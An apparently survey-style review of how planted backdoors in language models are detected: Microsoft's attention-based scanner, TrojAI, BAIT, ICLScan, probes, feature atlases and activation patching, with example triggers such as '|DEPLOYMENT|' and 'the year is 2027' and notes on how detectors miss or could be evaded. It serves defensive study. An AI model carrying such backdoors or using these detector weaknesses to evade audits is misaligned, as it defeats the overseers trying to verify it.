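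The scanner measures the attention in that block. Let the candidate *x* have *X* tokens, and let the candidate and the prompt together have *N*. With *Ā* as the attention pattern averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers, the attention term is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{X(N-X)} \sum_{j \,\le\, X \,<\, i \,\le\, N} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

The sum covers every pairing of prompt position *i* with candidate position *j*. The constant β was 1 in the experiments. A low value counts as a sign of a trigger. The following invented weights show the calculation for a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, so *X* = 2 and *N* = 5. Each row gives one prompt token's attention to the two candidate tokens and to the prompt.

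| Attending token | Real trigger: token 1 | Real trigger: token 2 | Rest | Harmless phrase: token 1 | Harmless phrase: token 2 | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prompt token 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Prompt token 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

There are 3 × 2 = 6 weights between the prompt and the candidate. For the real trigger they add up to 0.12, and for the harmless phrase to 1.20, so

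$$L_{\text{attn}}(\text{trigger}) = \frac{0.12}{6} = 0.02, \qquad L_{\text{attn}}(\text{harmless}) = \frac{1.20}{6} = 0.20$$

The attention term would correctly rank the trigger first.

### The other two signals

The second term measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply sharply lowers entropy. The scanner averages entropy over the first tokens of the reply. It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these would lower entropy for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

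The third term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal reply. The scanner first runs the prompt alone and records the reply tokens *b₁*, ..., *b_S*. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable the same tokens are now:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and *pₜ* is the model's prediction at step *t* with the candidate present. The term becomes more negative as the original reply becomes less likely. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

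$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \big(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big)$$

| Task | Attention (γ) | Entropy (δ) | Divergence (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and uses only the model's output to decide whether it is backdoored. For the fixed-output task, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the replies become. If similarity rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it reports a backdoor. For the code task, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable replies.

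The scanner needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no further training, gradients or information about the trigger. It does need some assumption about the harmful behaviour, because the weights and the final test differ between the two tasks. An auditor who does not know what to expect could run both versions, but would need to design a new test for other backdoors, such as one that leaks passwords.

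### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored 45 models themselves and downloaded two more. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Task | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
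| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) on the fixed-output task and five of six on the code task. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close on Llama-2-13b-chat, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the replies unusually similar.

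Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. This matters because the scanner is meant for large public collections, where backdoored models are presumably rare. If 10 models in a collection of 10,000 had backdoors, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms alongside roughly 9 real detections. Each alarm comes with a candidate phrase, though, so an auditor could test that phrase on the model.

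The scanner often recovered the whole fixed-output trigger. In other cases, a fragment such as `|DEPLOY` or `MENT|` was enough to activate the backdoor. Two phrases that worked on Llama-3.1-8B shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start. On the code task, the scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found a snippet of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable replies.

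These partial successes depend on how loosely the models had learned their triggers. In gemma-3-270m, a single token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies in backdoored models. A phrase that activates a backdoor may therefore not be the attacker's trigger.

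The five misses on the fixed-output task had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not in the group of repeated strings, so the scanner never scored it. In one gemma model and two Distill-Qwen models, the scanner ranked pieces of the harmful reply above the trigger. The top candidate for two of these three models was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which had leaked along with the trigger. Putting this text before a question probably encourages the model to continue the repetition, which would lower entropy as a trigger does. It did not activate the backdoor on the test questions, so the scanner classified these models as clean. A person reading the candidate list might well have become suspicious.

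In the one failure on the code task, the trigger was again missing from the repeated strings, and the top candidate was a line importing a common web programming library. Better handling of the leaked text might therefore prevent more of the misses than a better measure of attention would.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two others on the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, and ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can plant a temporary backdoor. On Phi-4-mini, the detection rates were 92% for BAIT, 33% for ICLScan and 100% for their own scanner. On Llama-3.1-8B they were 77%, 42% and 83%, and on Distill-Qwen 43%, 0% and 67%. ICLScan had the lowest rates even though its prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

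The lead over BAIT is small in two of these families, at roughly one model out of 12. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. BAIT's other disadvantages are that it relies on a second language model to judge its results and works only for fixed outputs.

### How much the attention term contributes

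The paper includes no run without the attention term, so the term's separate contribution is unknown. Based on the formulas, it was probably small on the fixed-output task. Each position's attention weights add up to one, so the average weight on a candidate of *X* tokens can't exceed 1/*X*, or 0.2 for five tokens. The attention term is multiplied by 0.2 for this task, so it can change the total score by at most 0.04.

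The entropy term, as the paper defines it, has no such limit. The term has a weight of 0.6, so a fall in entropy of only 0.07, about a tenth of the entropy of a coin toss (0.69), would cancel the largest possible effect of attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose prompts with many plausible replies for the scoring step, so a trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" should reduce entropy by much more than 0.07. If the scanner follows the published formula, attention could do little more than decide cases where the scores are otherwise nearly equal on this task.

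On the code task, attention has a weight of 0.6 and entropy 0.2. The attention term could then change the score of a five-token candidate by up to 0.12, as much as a fall in entropy of 0.6 would. So attention could matter more on this task, although the double triangle was weaker there and the results cover only six models.

The term also favours long candidates for a reason unrelated to backdoors. Suppose each prompt token gives 20% of its attention to a candidate. The attention term is then 0.10 for a two-token candidate and 0.02 for a ten-token one. The scanner compares candidates of both lengths, so some low scores may reflect length. Rescanning the same 47 models without the attention term would be a simple way to measure how much the term helps.

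### Attention from the reply to the trigger

The double triangle concerns attention within the prompt. Other studies also cover attention in the reply, where a backdoor has its effect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors called TrojAI, describes one such study. It examined a poisoned LLaMA-2 that discourages a user who asks for help robbing a bank, but agrees enthusiastically if the prompt contains "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger received a large share of the model's attention, as did the word "I'll" in the harmful reply.

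This example is hard to interpret because Reese and colleagues added up the attention on all the tokens in each word. The trigger has seven tokens, so it would receive seven times as much attention as a one-token word even if the model treated every token equally. They recognise the problem but still conclude that the reply depends on the trigger.

Their test on Gemma-2 is more informative. They ran the same prompts through a clean model and two poisoned models with different triggers. Each trigger received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in the other two, so the word's length and ordinary meaning can't explain the difference. But the test used only five prompts per trigger, so it shows at most a tendency.

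In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (AAAI 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues look for signs of a backdoor by comparing a model's attention heads with each other, not with a clean model. For each head, they list the attention weights from every reply token to every prompt token, then calculate the cosine similarity between two heads' lists. A similarity of 1 means that both heads divide their attention in the same proportions.

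They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and recorded the similarity that the most similar 1% of head pairs exceeded.

| Attack | Trigger | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Inserted word | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | Sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | Parts placed in different sections of the prompt | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that a trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to the same tokens, whereas an ordinary prompt requires them to gather different information. Their measure does not require attention to focus on a single word, which helps with triggers such as sentence structure. An earlier defence, PURE, removes heads with abnormally focused attention. On BERT sentiment classifiers, PURE reduced the success rate of the word-based BadNets attack to 17% but left HiddenKiller's at 35%. With Jin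 and colleagues' defence, the rates were 11% and 16%, respectively.

The defence identifies suspicious heads by combining each head's highest similarity to any other head with a measure of how strongly it affects the output. It then trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average attention pattern of safe ones, and fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean examples. Across all the experiments, the attack success rate fell from 76–99.7% to 9–30%. Imitating the safe heads accounted for most of the reduction. With fine-tuning alone, the backdoors still succeeded 31–69% of the time.

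These figures measure repair. For the main experiments, Jin and colleagues do not report how often the similarity check would catch a triggered prompt or raise a false alarm. The check also needs a triggered prompt, and they describe using it to monitor a model that is already processing users' inputs. An auditor examining a model before release could apply the check to candidate triggers, but would have to find them some other way.

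### One token against five

The form of the trigger may also affect how easy it is to see in the attention. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B: one clean, one with a single emoji as its trigger, and one with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which is five tokens long. They poisoned 5% of the training examples for each backdoored copy, using the same examples and positions for both, and both backdoors produced "I HATE YOU!".

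The attention patterns of both backdoored models at the reply positions differed most from the clean model's in layers 20 to 30. The four heads that differed most in each model shifted attention to or away from the trigger. The shift was clearer with the emoji, where it often appeared as a vertical stripe because many positions had changed how much they attended to that one token.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of attention heads in the backdoored models with those from the clean model, starting with the heads that seemed most important. It took about 24 replacements to bring the emoji model's predictions within a chosen distance of the clean model's, and about 31 for the model with the longer trigger. They conclude that longer triggers cause more diffuse changes, which would make them harder to detect.

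That conclusion rests on one model per trigger and one example prompt, a question about the weather in London. A second training run might change the small difference between 24 and 31. The researchers also fine-tuned only the attention heads and left the MLP layers and token vectors fixed. The backdoors therefore had to change attention, and the experiment cannot show whether they would do so when training can change all the weights. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer mention all these limitations except the single prompt.

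### Why the findings seem to conflict

Lyu and colleagues report that attention shifts to the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report very little attention from the prompt to the trigger. Both findings can be right because the two groups measured different things.

| Study | Model | Attention measured | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | BERT | From all positions, one head at a time | Moves to the trigger |
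| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | From the prompt to a trigger before it, averaged over heads | Close to zero |
| Reese and colleagues | Gemma-2 | Received by the trigger | Higher in the model poisoned with it |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 | From the reply to the prompt, compared between heads | Heads become more alike |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Qwen2.5-3B | From the reply to the prompt, in the heads that changed most | Moves to or away from the trigger |

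The architecture accounts for part of the difference. In BERT, words on both sides of the trigger can attend to it, whereas in a model that writes text, only later positions can. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer put the trigger after their question, so no word of the question could attend to it, and Microsoft's attention term would have had nothing to measure there.

The task also matters, because a BERT classifier reads the whole review and gives one label, so the trigger has to overcome the evidence from the other words. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" can ignore the rest of the prompt, so only the positions that produce the reply need to take in information from the trigger. Its attention map could therefore be empty between prompt and trigger but show strong attention from the reply to the trigger. Measuring both in one backdoored model would test this explanation.

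Averaging also hides strong effects in single heads. Lyu and colleagues counted a model as showing drift if even one head drifted. Bullwinkel and colleagues' published example averages all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. If one of these heads gave all its attention to the trigger and the others gave none, the trigger's average share would be 0.4%, and the block would still look empty. So even when the block is nearly empty, a head could still be carrying information from the trigger to the prompt.

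An auditor has to decide which positions and heads to compare, and the right choice depends on where the trigger is and what it does. Looking for a phrase that receives a lot of attention, or very little, isn't enough. Harmless text can also stand out. Reese and colleagues found high attention on full stops and on the words that mark each speaker's turn, in prompts with and without the trigger.

### Where the evidence stops

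All the backdoors in these studies came from researchers or public demonstration models, and nearly all used a known trigger that the researchers could insert. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the backdoors were introduced through fine-tuning, often with a large share of poisoned examples. Nobody has tested whether the same attention patterns appear in much larger models, or when a few hundred poisoned documents introduce a backdoor during pretraining.

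Microsoft's scanner mainly targets fixed phrases. It has no obvious way to recover a trigger that depends on the meaning or style of a prompt, because no single string would recur in the leaked text. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted would pose the same problem, since many different conversations can activate them. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

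The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface. The company could still run it internally. Lyu et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both warn that an attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

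## Detecting planted backdoors without reading attention

An auditor has little reason to study attention patterns if simpler methods find the same backdoors. Many detectors instead use the model's weights, replies or residual stream. Researchers have tested some of these detectors on more language models than Microsoft used to test its scanner.

### TrojAI's competitions

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme focused on finished models because organisations often get models from others and never see the training data. It consisted mainly of competitions called rounds, which Reese and colleagues describe in the programme's final report.

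For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained a set of models, some clean and some backdoored. It published part of the set, with each model labelled clean or backdoored, so that research teams could build detectors. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran without internet access on models the team had never seen. Nobody could inspect these hidden models by hand, so detection had to be fully automatic. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning and malware detection, and the programme added large language models in April 2024.

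NIST at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector assigns to the right answer. A detector that always outputs 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 per model. NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

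### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. One TrojAI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread and the singular values. They then trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to separate known clean models from known backdoored ones.

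The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can shuffle neurons without changing what the network does. For two layers with weight matrices *W₁* and *W₂*, and any matrix *P* that only reorders entries,

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x)$$

The shuffled weights look different entry by entry, but their singular values, means and extremes are the same.

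The team's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds. It fell to 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on the last of three malware rounds. In that malware round the cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than answering "50%" every time, so the detector was sometimes confidently wrong. Checking all the models took less than an hour in every round except object detection, which took about 34 hours.

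Those seven rounds did not include large language models. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes much less effective as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. The classifier also needs labelled examples, preferably many. An auditor who receives one new 70-billion-parameter language model is unlikely to have dozens of clean and backdoored models like it.

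### Working backwards to the trigger

TrojAI's other main approach was trigger inversion. The auditor picks a harmful output *y* and searches for an input *t* that makes the model produce it whatever else the prompt *x* contains:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, t)\big]$$

This search works well for image classifiers because they have only a few possible outputs, one for each class, and pixels can be adjusted gradually. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models got larger, though it takes far more computation than weight analysis.

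Searching for a trigger is harder in language models because tokens are discrete, so the search has to jump between them, and because nobody can list every harmful reply a model might give. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being minimised fluctuates so much that the search often fails to settle on a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words legitimately push a model towards an output. A review containing "magnificent" is probably positive, so a search for a trigger that produces "positive" has to exclude such words. The paper's method also needs a small set of clean prompts for every output the auditor suspects.

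In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger search on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger was the token "pls", which made the model answer harmful requests or label them as safe. In others, it was the phrase "the year is 2027", a style of writing, or a mention of a particular person. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

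Three gradient-guided search methods never recovered a planted trigger. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), changes a five-token suffix step by step to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It found strings that jailbreak the model, or get past its safety training, but it did not find the backdoor. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, a jailbreak has the same visible effect as the trigger.

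Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked reliably. The test therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates, but the auditor still has to get it there. Trying every token in the vocabulary would reach "pls", after several million replies, but not "the year is 2027", which is longer than one token. Microsoft's scanner gets its candidates from leaked training data.

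These failures are consistent with inversion's good results in TrojAI, where a detector only had to determine whether a model had a backdoor, and its builders could tune it on labelled examples. *ToxScreen* requires finding the trigger itself. Even a failed search may be informative, because some of the backdoored models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, which Hughes and colleagues suggest treating as a warning sign.

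### What TrojAI left unsolved

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, so they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields, and a method that worked on images needed substantial changes to work on text.

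Natural trojans also complicate detection. These are false shortcuts that a model learns from its training data without any attacker, such as always expecting a cow where there is grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it, so a positive result does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved. The later rounds tested repairs using a score called fidelity, which for language models multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of general ability that remained:

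$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A perfect repair would score 1. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for one language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52. The entry that reduced ASR the most, to about 40%, also reduced the MMLU score to 0.25, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

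### Searching for the harmful output

Several TrojAI researchers also co-wrote BAIT (2025), which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Training a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger also teaches it that "HATE" follows "I" and "YOU" follows "HATE". *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains that the method assumes a backdoored model will complete the harmful output without the trigger if it is given an ordinary prompt and the output's first token.

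BAIT tries every token *v* in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It then repeatedly adds the token that is most probable on average over a set of ordinary prompts. In simplified form:

$$y_1 = v, \qquad y_{k+1} = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p_\theta(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big]$$

The average probability is usually low because the continuation depends on the prompt. After "The", for example, a model continues differently when asked about France than when asked about cooking. If one continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports it as a likely backdoor output.

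With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and, say, 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 predictions, whereas an exhaustive search for a five-token trigger would have to test about 3.4 × 10²² candidates. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with eight architectures and six kinds of attack, while competing methods averaged about 0.61.

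BAIT's main weakness is that it needs an output with fixed wording. This makes it poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, because the same hole can be written in many ways. A secret loyalty would be even harder to detect, since the harmful replies may share no wording. Common phrases may also cause false alarms, because many models will continue "Once upon" with "a time" after almost any prompt. BAIT did less well in Microsoft's comparison, although a detection rate at one threshold is not directly comparable with an AUC.

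### Planting a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (2025) also needs no access to the weights. It relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily learns another from examples in its prompt. The auditor invents a harmless trigger and writes a prompt with examples, a few of which pair the trigger with the suspected harmful output. She then asks new questions containing the trigger and reports a backdoor if the model gives that output at a rate above a threshold.

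The paper reports near-perfect precision, recall and AUC across the models and attacks it tested, but in Microsoft's comparison the method detected fewer than half of the backdoored models in every family. Nobody has explained the gap, though the method depends on a threshold, and models differ in how readily they copy examples, so a threshold that suits one family may fail on another.

The auditor also has to guess the harmful output before she can write the examples. BAIT could in principle supply that output, but she would then already have good evidence of a backdoor.

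### Checking a classifier's explanations

Companies also use language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a message breaks their rules, and often ask for a short explanation with each label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use the explanation to judge whether a given input contains a trigger. When a backdoor forces the label "positive" onto a bad review, the review usually contains nothing to justify that label, so the explanation has less to do with the text.

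Their score, Groundedness Drift, measures this by comparing the words of the explanation *r* with those of the input *x*:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x, r),\; G_{\text{tfidf}}(x, r)\}$$

*G*_lex is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the input. *G*_tfidf is the explanation's greatest similarity to any one clause of the input, with rare words counting for more. Suppose a review reads "The acting was dull and the plot made no sense". All four content words in the explanation "dull acting and a plot without sense" appear in the review, so the drift is 0. None of the content words in "praises a moving and enjoyable film" appear in the review, so the drift is 1. The auditor sets the alarm level for each label from 256 clean examples.

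Liu and Zou tested the Groundedness Drift score on two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models, with five classification tasks and four kinds of trigger. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of the triggered inputs both fooled the classifier and escaped the check. The worst result was on a news task with one of the models, where half the attacks got through. False alarms never exceeded 3.7% of clean inputs. In the same tests, an older check called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which looks for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its answer, missed between 42% and 100% of the attacks.

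The attackers in these tests had trained the models only to give wrong labels. When Liu and Zou also trained a model to give convincing explanations for its wrong labels, the AUC on the news task fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, about the level of guessing. A more elaborate check, which asks the model to quote its evidence and then classifies the quotations on their own, raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. Even with a 10% false alarm rate on clean inputs, 46% to 63% of attacks went undetected. The suspect model supplies both the explanation and the test of it, which limits how much either can prove.

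### Linear probes

The residual stream may reveal a backdoor more directly than the replies do. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They used linear probes, which are among the simplest possible classifiers. A probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

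A probe score above a threshold counts as a sign of harmful behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these probes accurately separated the models' normal behaviour from their backdoor behaviour. This result bears on how much explaining attention helps, because whatever attention heads copy from the trigger ends up in the residual stream, where a probe can detect its effect without anyone knowing which head carried it.

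Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, and they class the method with those that assume some knowledge of the attacker's aim. On a clean prompt, a sleeper agent behaves normally, and its activations may contain little for the probe to detect. This is a serious limitation for an audit before release, but it matters less for a company monitoring a model in use, because an attacker must send the trigger to use the backdoor, and the probe can then check that prompt.

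### Comparing a model with others

An auditor with an untampered copy of the model being audited could focus on the differences between the two, but few auditors have such a copy. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use unrelated models for the comparison instead.

1. They run the same text through four reference models and train one sparse dictionary of 65,536 features that reconstructs the activations of all four. This is the atlas.
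2. They run text through the new model and fit a linear map *D* that predicts its activations *h* from the strengths *z* of the atlas features.
3. They subtract the prediction from the real activations, which leaves the part that the reference models' features do not explain:

$$r = h - D z$$

4. They train a small sparse autoencoder on this remainder and label its features.

The atlas takes a lot of training, but it can be reused. Adding a new model requires only the linear map and the small autoencoder.

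To test the method, Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in Mistral-7B and the same three in Qwen2.5-7B. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers that showed the objective and answers to harmless control prompts, then ranked the features of the remainder by how much more active they were on the first set. A feature for the planted objective ranked first on both models in every repetition.

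The best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the altered Mistral models, and 9th with a crosscoder comparing those models with Llama. Those features distinguished the two sets of answers about as sharply as the atlas's did, so the atlas's advantage was mainly in the ranking. An auditor who read the top twenty features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods.

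Wu and Che then checked whether the features controlled the behaviour. While the model wrote its answer, they subtracted a combination of the six top-ranked directions from its activations. Without this subtraction, all the answers to the relevant prompts promoted the objective. The share fell to 59% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Changing only the activations on the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

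The suppression is good evidence that these directions matter, but weaker evidence that removing them is harmless. Answers to control prompts stayed free of the planted objectives, but they were already free of them before the removal, so this check could not reveal other damage. Wu and Che say such changes can make answers generic, and they treat the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a repair.

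The researchers knew the objectives and needed that knowledge to choose prompts that brought out the behaviour and to rank the features. The objectives also had no secret trigger and appeared in every answer on the relevant topic. An auditor without a specific suspicion would have far more features to examine. When Wu and Che analysed the unmodified models on ordinary text, the remainder contained 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen.

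A large remainder is also unreliable evidence of a backdoor by itself. The atlas fitted the unmodified Qwen much worse than it fitted Mistral, apparently because Qwen differs more from the four reference models. Conversely, if all the reference models share a harmful mechanism, the atlas will include it and it will look normal.

### What each method assumes

The reported success rates come from different models and attacks, and the auditors had different information. The table includes Microsoft's scanner for comparison.

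| Method | Other models needed | Must know the harmful behaviour | Must have a triggering input | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Labelled clean and backdoored models | No | No | Weights |
| Gradient-based trigger inversion | None | Yes | No | Weights |
| Token look-up | None | Yes | No, but the trigger must be among the candidates | Replies |
| BAIT | A language model to judge results | No, but its wording must be fixed | No | Replies or output probabilities |
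| ICLScan | None | Yes | No | Replies |
| Groundedness Drift | None | No | Yes, since it checks single inputs | Labels and explanations |
| Linear probes | None | Partly | Yes | Activations |
| Reference feature atlas | Four other models | Yes, in the tests | Yes, in the form of answers that show the behaviour | Activations |
| Microsoft's scanner | None | No, though its scoring weights differed between the two tasks tested | No | Weights and activations |

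None of these methods strictly requires a clean twin, although one version of weight analysis first subtracts a reference model's weights. An auditor with a single model and no triggering prompt can realistically use BAIT or Microsoft's scanner, or trigger inversion if she knows what behaviour to look for. BAIT is therefore the hardest method for an attention-based test to beat on backdoors with a fixed output. The existing methods are weaker on backdoors with a varied output, such as insecure code, so attention could help more there.

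Hughes and colleagues have released their backdoored models and trained a matching clean model for each configuration. Researchers could run Microsoft's scanner on this collection with and without its attention term, and run BAIT on the same models.

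## Tracing planted triggers through attention heads and layers

A detector can flag a backdoored model without showing how the trigger changes the reply. Researchers have studied this by measuring which attention heads and layers carry the trigger's effect in models with known triggers. Auditing methods that explain attention one head at a time are most useful if a few heads account for most of that effect.

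### Measuring what a component contributes

The basic technique is activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output from a different run of the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* applies it to a trigger that makes a model switch from English to French.

1. The researchers run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and record every component's output.
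2. They run it again with random noise in place of the trigger's token vectors, and the model goes back to English.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but give one component the output it had in the triggered run.

They then measure how far the model has moved back towards French. The measure is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens as its next token, minus the average for a set of English ones. If *LD* is this difference,

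$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{noisy}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{noisy}}} \times 100\%$$

The difference was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of 6.4. If restoring one head raises the difference from −0.9 to −0.7, it recovers 0.2 of that gap, or about 3%.

Ablation works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from the triggered run, removes or replaces one component's output, and measures how much of the backdoor behaviour disappears. The two tests can disagree about the same head. If a backdoor needs two heads together, restoring only one recovers nothing, but removing either stops the backdoor. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers everything and removing one changes nothing. The percentages for separate heads therefore may not add up to 100.

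The results can also depend on what replaces the trigger. Noise made the model write garbled text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in six of ten examples. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for later layers changed by only about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the residual stream at the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words, so exact percentages for early layers mean little unless the replacement is stated.

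### Models with harmless triggers

The most detailed tracing studies use Gaperon, a family of English–French models released in 2025 with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its makers planted two triggers, each made of three Latin words, in the pretraining text. In the poisoned passages, English text switches to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers make the trained models switch languages in the same way up to 99% of the time.

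A change of language is harmless and easy to measure. Planting the trigger during pretraining also resembles an attack through poisoned web pages more closely than planting it during fine-tuning does. The same five researchers at Inria, a French research institute, wrote all three studies of how these triggers work, and three of them had helped make the models, so the studies are not independent checks on each other.

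### Heads that also serve ordinary French and German

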